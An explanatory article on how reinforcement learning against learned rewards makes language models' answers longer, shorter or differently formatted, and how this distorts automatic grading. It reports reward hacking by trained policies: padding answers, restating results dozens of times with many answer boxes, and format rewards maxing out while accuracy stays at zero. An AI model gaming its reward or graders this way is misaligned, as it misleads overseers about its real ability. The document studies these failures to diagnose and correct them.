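# Length and format drift in language models trained against learned rewards, and its effect on automatic grading

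## How is a language model trained on a learned reward, and how are its answers graded?

The form of a language model's answers often changes during reinforcement learning. Length drift is a change in how long the answers are, and format drift is a change in their layout or in where and how the final result appears. Either can happen while the share of correct answers stays the same. But the scores used in training and the tests used to measure its outcome both depend on form as well as content, so drift can be mistaken for a gain or loss of ability.

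A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

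Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model viewed as a distribution over answers is called the policy. An answer ends when the computer draws a special end token, so any training that makes this token more or less probable changes how long the answers are.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. If it is then given a question, it continues the text instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those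 answers more probable. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe many others followed, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million.

This stage already determines much of the form of a model's answers. Lambert describes two popular mathematics datasets, one that puts the final result in an answer box and one that puts it after the words "The answer is:". Training on both can give worse results than training on only one.

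Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write a good answer, but for many requests it is easier to judge which of two answers is better. Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer was preferred. These preferences can come from sources other than paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used human labels on long answers to open questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and synthetic pairs in which the rejected answer was generated with a prompt asking for unhelpful output.

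A reward model turns these comparisons into a number. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

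Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, so a single score has no absolute meaning. More important for drift, the data record which answer won but not why. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. If annotators chose the better-argued answers, and those also tended to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by giving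 longer answers higher scores.

### The training objective

In the reinforcement learning stage nobody supplies a model answer. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this process tends to find text that scores well for the wrong reasons, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to the model it started from:

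$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the policy often gives answers the starting model would almost never give.

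This objective has a known solution, which shows how a small preference for some form of answer can grow:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model gives two equally correct answers equally often, but the longer one scores 0.1 higher. At $\beta=0.04$, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the best policy gives the longer answer $e^{2.5}$, or about twelve, times as often as the shorter one. At 0.12, their stronger penalty setting, the factor is about 2.3. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves the model in the same direction. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, whether better reasoning or more headings, so it doesn't specifically protect content.

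The size of the scores also matters, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note. Lambert lists several reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) whose developers dropped the penalty altogether, on the grounds that their training runs were longer and their rewards were harder to exploit.

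Both of the usual optimisers use an *advantage*, the amount by which an answer did better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets the expected reward from a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward an answer will receive. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, that token contributes nothing more to updates from the same batch.

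Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic and so saves the memory that a second large network would take. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and compares each one with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward is one number for the whole answer, every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, whether it is part of the working, a heading or the final result.

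### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

The $r$ in the objective need not come from a reward model. Five kinds of score recur in the literature:

| Source of the score | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pairs of answers with a recorded preference | One number for the whole answer |
| Process reward model | Solutions with a label on each step | A score at the end of each step |
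| Critic | Rewards that the policy's own answers receive during training | A prediction, at each token, of the reward still to come |
| Model judge | General training, plus instructions in a prompt | A grade, or a choice between two answers |
| Verifiable reward | Nothing: a program applies a key or a set of tests | Usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect |

A learned reward is any score that a trained model gives. The standard case is a score from a reward model. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so training also requires a way to combine those scores. *DeepSeekMath* gives each token the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so a token's reward depends on the number of those steps as well as their quality.

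PPO normally uses a critic only as a baseline. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes freezing a trained critic and using its score for the finished answer as the reward. The method needs a correction for length bias, which occurs when a score changes with length even though the answer's quality or correctness stays the same. Without the correction, the policy can raise its reward by changing length alone.

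A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. The judging prompt of MT-Bench, an early test for chat models, contains a question, two answers, and instructions to give a short explanation and a verdict. It also includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers, so the test's designers evidently saw length as a risk.

A verifiable reward replaces judgement with a check by a program. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the number 77 from the answer and compares it with the key. For code, the program runs the policy's solution against unit tests. A pleasant manner does not increase the reward, but the program has to be able to find the result in the answer.

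In GRPO, if every answer in a group is correct, a verifiable reward of 1 or 0 gives them all the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A learned reward will still score the correct answers differently. The update then depends on whatever else affects the score, which may be clearer reasoning or merely length and layout.

### Three ways of grading

After training, developers test the policy on fixed sets of questions called benchmarks. Graders, like rewards, turn a text into a number, often using the same tools.

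When a question has a known answer, graders usually extract the final answer from the model's text and compare it with a key. The program that finds the answer is called an answer extractor, and the extraction rate is the share of outputs in which it finds one. An output where it finds nothing normally counts as wrong. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took several extractors from public code and found that they look in different places: some read only the last answer box, while another looks for a line that begins "Answer:".

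String matching is a cruder method, in which the grader either compares the output with the expected text character by character or searches the output for that text. Benchmarks graded this way often use prompts that specify exactly how the answer should end. Tülu 3's prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, requires a fixed closing phrase with the letter in parentheses. A model that words its last sentence differently can lose the point even if it gives the right letter, and Lambert warns that scores can collapse when the expected format does not match the way a model writes.

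Developers can avoid the problem on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of reading a written answer. This method is more common for models straight out of pretraining. For models that have gone through the later stages, graders usually work from generated text.

A model judge grades answers to questions that have no single right answer, typically by comparing two models' answers and calculating how often each model wins. Singhal and colleagues used twelve simulated annotators, all built on commercial language models, with 500 test prompts per task, and cautioned that this measure may also have length biases. If it does, grading can repeat the error made in training, because a policy that learned to write longer answers to get a higher reward is then graded by a judge that also favors length.

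Benchmark scores can vary even when nothing in the test set-up changes. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, a fully open model, this variation had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points on most of the benchmarks. A much larger difference is unlikely to be chance, but it can still come from the prompt, the sampling settings or the form of the answers.

### Length drift and format drift

Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" A policy might answer in any of these ways:

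| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| At length | To find a percentage of a number, write the percentage as a decimal and multiply. Here 15% is 0.15, and 0.15 × 80 = 12. As a check, 10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, which together make 12. So 15% of 80 is 12. |
| As a bare result | 12 |
| Under headings | **Method:** Multiply 80 by 0.15. **Result:** 12 |
| In an answer box | 0.15 × 80 = `\boxed{12}` |

All four answers are correct. The box is a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result, and it became a convention in this field because a program can find it easily. A grader that compares the whole output with the key "12" accepts only the bare result, while one that reads only answer boxes accepts only the last row.

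Length drift is a change during training in how long the policy's answers are, for instance because it starts or stops explaining its work. The natural measure is the average number of tokens per answer on a fixed set of prompts, because harder prompts call for longer answers and a different set could change the average. Format drift is a change during training in the layout of answers, or in where and how they state the final answer. The two overlap, because headings take up tokens, but a policy that switches from "the answer is 12" to `\boxed{12}` changes its format with little effect on length.

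Length drift also differs from length bias, which is a property of a score, not a policy. Answers can grow longer even when the reward is unbiased, if longer reasoning helps the policy reach correct results. Lambert describes this as the usual pattern in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, and contrasts it with early preference training, where answers grew longer for marginal gains in preference rankings.

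The reward and the grader both depend on the form of an answer, so their scores can rise or stay flat regardless of whether the answers improve. In Lyu's study, one model ended its answer to a question about a runner's average speed with the sentence "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After reinforcement learning, the model ended with the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that detects only boxes marks the first wrong and the second right, so the measured score rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a reward for correct format that climbs to its maximum of 1.0 during training while measured accuracy stays at 0. This can happen because the policy produces the required pattern with nothing in it, or because the policy uses a different notation from the one the extractor detects.

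## Why do answers usually get longer under a reward model trained on preferences?

When a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, reinforcement learning can make answers much longer on average. The solution to the training objective shows how much longer they can get.

### From a small reward per token to a large shift in length

Let $\ell(y)$ be the number of tokens in an answer, and suppose the reward has two parts:

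$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+a\,\ell(y)$$

Here $a$ is the reward for each extra token, and $q$ covers everything else that affects the score. Suppose also that $q$ is independent of length among the starting model's answers to a prompt. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the sum over all answers of a given length, $q$ contributes the same factor at every length, so only the length term changes the distribution of lengths:

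$$p^{*}(\ell)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell)\,\exp(a\ell/\beta)$$

If the starting lengths roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{a\ell}{\beta}\;=\;-\frac{\big(\ell-\mu-a\sigma^2/\beta\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The new distribution is also normal and has the same variance, but its mean has moved by $a\sigma^2/\beta$.

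Take a starting model whose answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, and set $\beta=0.1$ and $a=0.002$. The average rises by $0.002\times3600/0.1=72$ tokens, to 272. The reward for length behind this shift is small. An extra 50 tokens adds 0.1 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula wins 52.5% of comparisons against an otherwise equal answer. The policy still lengthens its answers because the extra 72 tokens add 0.144 points of reward on average and only 0.072 of KL penalty.

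The sign of $a$ sets the direction. With $a=-0.002$, the same model's answers would shrink to 128 tokens. Some rewards favor short answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, it gave lower scores to longer answers, and training against it did not lengthen answers. The variance matters because the policy moves towards lengths that the starting model already produces. Because $\beta$ is in the denominator, a weaker penalty allows a larger shift. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compares a summarizer trained with $\beta=0.05$ to one trained with no penalty. Without the penalty, the summaries were over four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones in 58% of comparisons.

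In practice, $q$ is rarely independent of length. Lamparth and colleagues solve a more general case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of several normally distributed features that may be correlated with one another. Applied to length, their solution becomes

$$\text{shift in mean length}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell,r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. This reduces to $a\sigma^2/\beta$ when $q$ is independent of length. It also means that answers can grow when $a$ is zero. If the reward model scores only the number of useful examples, and longer answers contain more of them, the policy will still write longer answers.

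In a real reward model, $a$ is not constant either. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. The pressure to lengthen should therefore be strongest on a policy that starts with short answers and should weaken as its answers grow.

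### How much of the gain in reward comes from length?

Researchers had noticed for years that answers grew longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward length explained. They trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons), Stack (100,000 pairs ranked by upvotes), and RLCD (40,000 synthetic pairs).

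They then used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters against each reward model. Average length rose in all three settings, and on WebGPT it more than doubled.

To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, they sorted answers from before and after training by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. They took the difference in average reward within each bucket, then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

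| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model: PPO on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model: PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
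| Win rate over starting model: longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from moving to lengths that the reward model already scored higher. That estimate rests on few comparable answers, because training lengthened them so much that the lengths before and after hardly overlapped. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose answers stayed closer to their original lengths. The pattern held, with 15% of the gain on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD not due to length.

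The higher share on Stack has at least two possible explanations. Technical questions may give a reward model more to learn from besides length. Also, the starting model's answers on Stack were already close to the limit of about 256 tokens, so the policy had little room to raise its reward by writing more.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained with a reward that depended only on length:

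$$R^{*}(y)=1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It does not measure whether the answer is correct, relevant or readable. Yet simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model about as often as they preferred policies trained on the real reward models: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

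A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't be the whole explanation, because win rates did not rise consistently with average length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Length-only training without a KL penalty averaged 167 tokens and won 53%.

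Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the KL penalty makes the difference. Repetition and filler are improbable under the starting model, so they incur a large penalty, and adding descriptive detail may reach the target with the smallest penalty. Whatever the mechanism, a win over the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model measures anything beyond length, since a reward that did not depend on content produced similar wins.

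### How preference data creates the bias

The preference data lean slightly towards longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer in a pair was preferred 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Zhao and colleagues report 58% for the test portion of a dataset from Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.

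Even the weakest of these preferences for longer answers is enough to cause a large shift. In WebGPT, annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Suppose a reward model trained on this data could detect only which answer in a pair was longer. It would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points. At $\beta=0.04$, the setting in the standard runs, the best policy would then multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e^{5.7}$, or roughly 300. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the policy would end up giving the shorter one only about once in 300 answers.

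Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models depended heavily on length, although real reward models can detect more than that. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

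To find out why, they tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair throughout training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from them. Where the model became confident, its predictions closely followed length. When it was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was labeled as better. The model seems to have learned to favor longer answers from a small set of easy pairs, then applied that rule everywhere.

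If the lean in the data were the whole cause, removing it should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, at every size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. They then trained new reward models:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
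| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Balancing failed differently on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length but left a reward model barely better than chance, which suggests that the original had mostly learned to prefer longer answers. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. One possible reason is that balancing equalizes the number of pairs won by longer and shorter answers, but not how much the model learns from each group. If the pairs in which the longer answer won are also the clearest cases, they can still dominate training. Consistent with this, after Singhal and colleagues removed the RLCD pairs that were hardest for the model to separate, the remaining data still produced the same strong correlation with length. The bias is not inevitable, since the balanced reward model on Stack kept useful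 accuracy with almost no correlation.

Shen and colleagues independently found the same bias in reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They describe length as a confounder, a factor linked to both the content of an answer and the annotators' choice. Standard tests can miss the problem because held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and have the same link between length and preference. A reward model that relies on length can therefore score well on the test but give misleading rewards once training moves the policy's answers away from that data.

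Their results also show that a correlation alone does not predict how much answers will grow. They trained three policies, each with its own reward model:

| Starting model | Correlation of reward with length | Growth in average length under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 2% |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 7% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 34% |

The model with the weakest correlation grew the most. The covariance formula allows for this, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations:

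$$\text{shift in mean length}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma\,s}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A weak correlation can produce a large shift if lengths or rewards vary widely. Shen and colleagues did not report these spreads, so we can't use the formula to confirm that this happened. The three runs may also have ended at different distances from their optimum.

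### Do current reward models still lengthen answers?

Newer reward models depend much less on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, with four more recent ones. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark's ranking at the time. They note that the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

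Those correlations pool answers to different prompts, so some of the link could arise because certain prompts call for longer answers. Reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues measured these directly by having a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and correlating length with reward inside each set. They used open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

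| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |

These figures are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Part of the difference may come from the prompts and the model that wrote the answers, since even the old DeBERTa model has a fairly low correlation here. Three of the four newer models still tend to score longer answers higher on open-ended instructions, but this tendency has nearly vanished in all four on mathematics.

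Even a weak correlation between length and reward could make answers much longer at the optimum. If rewards for one prompt had a standard deviation of one point, a correlation of 0.134 at $\beta=0.02$ would imply a shift of almost seven standard deviations in length. A policy is unlikely to get that far, because training stops earlier and the link between length and reward flattens. Training runs are therefore needed to measure how much answers grow in practice.

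Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. After 600 steps of GRPO at $\beta=0.02$ with no length penalty, average answer length had risen from 192 to 204 tokens, or about 6%. The 95% interval for the trained policies is 194 to 212, and the starting figure has no interval, so the growth is barely distinguishable from zero. Answers were also capped at 256 tokens during training, which would have limited any increase. Still, WebGPT's answers more than doubled in length under a similar cap, and the contrast suggests that better preference data has removed much of the pressure toward longer answers.

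Other learned rewards can also favor longer answers. In rubric-based training, a model judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy earns points for those it meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a topic or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analyzed. The rest penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

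That evidence is correlational, but it matches the case in which $a$ is zero and the covariance is positive. A rubric can favor longer answers without mentioning length, because an answer that covers more topics has more chances to meet a criterion and usually takes more words.

### Longer answers can also be better

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because a longer answer can be more informative. In one of their examples, the model was asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO it chose paper cups and plastic cups, but afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and explained why a magnet would not separate the other mixtures.

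Another of their examples shows the opposite. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph that began with muscle control, moved through safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. That is an odd explanation, since people are asleep at the time.

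There is more systematic evidence that length and quality overlap. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who attribute part of the correlation between length and reward to the amount of information in an answer. They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who identified prompts on which annotators favor the longer answer and found that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. A reward model that ignored length completely would therefore sometimes mispredict which answer people prefer.

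Some people may also like long answers for their own sake. If so, a reward model that scores them higher is accurate, and the policy is doing what it was trained to do. But annotators chose the shorter answer in 44% of the WebGPT comparisons, and forum users' votes favored it in about 40% of the Stack pairs, so the preference for length was far from universal. Such a preference justifies the reward model's scores better than the policy's behavior, because optimization can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform style, even for people or questions better served by a short answer.

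The bucket analysis shows that on WebGPT and RLCD the learned reward rose mainly because answers moved to lengths with higher scores, while on Stack such moves account for a little under half of the gain. It doesn't show how much of the added length was useful. If the policy adds 80 tokens and the answer moves to a different bucket, the analysis attributes the whole gain in reward to length, whether those tokens are a relevant explanation or padding. The analysis also measures quality only through the reward model, so it misses any improvement that the reward model can't detect.

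The buckets also have the weakness of matching answers by length and not by question. A 120-token answer is long for the WebGPT model before training but short for it afterwards. The two groups in a bucket may therefore be responses to different kinds of question, which would partly explain the difference in their rewards.

Separating length from quality requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Fein and colleagues did this with problems from GSM8K. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of similar length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They tested how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

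The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but it usually chose correctly when that solution was wordy. Both versions were correct, so the extra words must have raised the score. For this model, at least on school mathematics, length was not merely a stand-in for quality. Several of the newer models had the reverse fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

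## When does a learned reward make answers shorter?

Some training runs deliberately shorten answers by penalizing length. A learned reward can also shorten them without any such penalty, for reasons unrelated to whether people like short answers. In the clearest case, the reward came from a model trained only to predict whether an answer was correct.

### A critic that gave long answers lower scores

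In *Unlocking the Critic*, researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 45,000 long worked solutions in mathematics, then trained it with PPO on a verifiable reward. During PPO, the critic was trained on about 563,000 answers, and its output came to approximate the probability that an answer would be correct. The researchers then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's score in place of the answer key.

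The critic did its original job well, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same problem about 84% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would have worked 58% of the time. But the critic's scores also fell with length. The average score was 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers and 0.13 for those that hit the token limit. Much of that drop was justified, because the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 14%. The rest was length bias, since longer answers still scored lower when the answers compared were to the same problem and were both correct or both incorrect (correlation −0.43).

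A critic can acquire a bias toward short answers by predicting well. If the working in an answer gives no clue about whether the result is right, the best prediction is the success rate for answers of that length, which is 92% for the shortest group and 14% for answers at the length limit. Unless the critic can check the working completely, it will score a long correct answer lower than a short correct one. The lower score is reasonable as a forecast but creates a bad incentive, because cutting out the reasoning doesn't make an answer correct.

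When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. The average reward exceeded the policy's true accuracy by 0.19 at the start of the run and by 0.70 at the end. The policy had largely stopped reasoning, but the critic gave its answers scores that implied they were probably right.

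That run used an earlier policy and critic than the paper's other experiments, and a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 5,120, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. The problem recurred with the later policy and critic, where training on the raw score shortened answers by 35% in 87 steps.

### Correcting the critic's score

To remove the bias, the researchers estimated how the score changed with length among answers with the same outcome. They sorted a sample of answers into ten groups by length. In each group, they took the average score of the correct answers and subtracted the average for all correct answers. They did the same for the incorrect answers and averaged the two differences. This gives a curve $b(\ell)$, which they subtracted from the critic's score $v$:

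$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)-b(\ell(y))$$

The curve is positive for short answers and negative for long ones, so subtracting it lowers the reward for short answers and raises it for long ones. The gap in reward between correct and incorrect answers remains.

Of four runs, one applied none of this correction, two followed the curve up to a certain length and held the correction constant beyond that, and one used the whole curve. The researchers measured the strength of each correction by how much it varied among eight answers to the same problem, as a percentage of the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers.

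| Correction applied | Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Up to 2,828 tokens | 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Up to 3,558 tokens | 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Whole curve | 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy scored 21.2% on it, and PPO with a verifiable reward peaked at 25.0%.

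Whether answers got shorter or longer depended on the strength of the correction. They shrank with no correction, and with the whole curve they grew until 97% of the training answers hit the token limit. That run reached the highest AIME score in the paper, then lost 13 points. Three of the four runs ended below the starting policy.

Correcting the whole bias made answers longer instead of holding them steady, probably because a single curve can't fit both correct and incorrect answers. After the researchers subtracted a similar curve, the correlation between length and score was still −0.26 among correct answers but had become +0.22 among incorrect ones. A policy that couldn't solve a problem could therefore raise its reward by writing a longer answer.

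The sweep is limited because it has only four runs, they stopped at different steps, and one AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points. It also can't show whether the extra length helped the best run reach its peak, because the correction changed length and accuracy together. A variant that used GRPO-style group comparisons with the whole curve gave almost the same result. Its answers grew by 33%, and its accuracy peaked at 28.3% before falling to 15.8%.

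### Restated answers

To find out what had gone wrong in the run with the whole curve, the researchers inspected 256 training answers at each of several points:

| | Step 1 | Step 110 (peak) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Times an answer stated its result | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Answer boxes per answer | 1.6 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
| Answers that never ended their reasoning section | 25% | 36% | 91% |
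| Training accuracy, whole text | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Training accuracy, last answer box only | 43.0% | 50.0% | 46.9% |

By step 250, a typical answer stated its result 68 times. Between steps 110 and 250, the number of restatements rose about sixteenfold while average length rose by 12%, so length gave little warning of the change. A search for copied text would also have missed it, because word-for-word repetition stayed at or below 1%. Across the inspected points, accuracy on held-out problems had a correlation of −0.87 with restatement and −0.51 with length. In the run with the weakest correction, the restatement count rose only from 1.9 to 2.6.

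A typical answer contained 35 answer boxes, so the program that checked results might have been giving credit for one lucky guess among many. The researchers tested this by counting only the last box. Training accuracy changed by at most 5.1 points, with no trend over time, so the extra boxes were not hiding a collapse in training accuracy. The critic's average score also stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy throughout the run. Even at step 250, training accuracy was above its starting value, and accuracy fell only on held-out problems.

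### Turning the score into a yes or no

The researchers stopped the drift by replacing the corrected score with a decision:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x,y)-b(\ell(y))>0.5215\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold was set so that the share of answers above it matched the share that were correct in a sample of 512. On that sample, the rule agreed with the answer key 93.4% of the time. Once an answer passes the threshold, changing its length can't increase its reward. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. These runs used a 91% correction, stronger than any in the sweep, so the stability must have come from the threshold rather than a gentler correction.

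With a threshold of 0.6 and no correction for length, answers still became 20% shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 4 points. A long answer just below the threshold could presumably still pass by becoming shorter.

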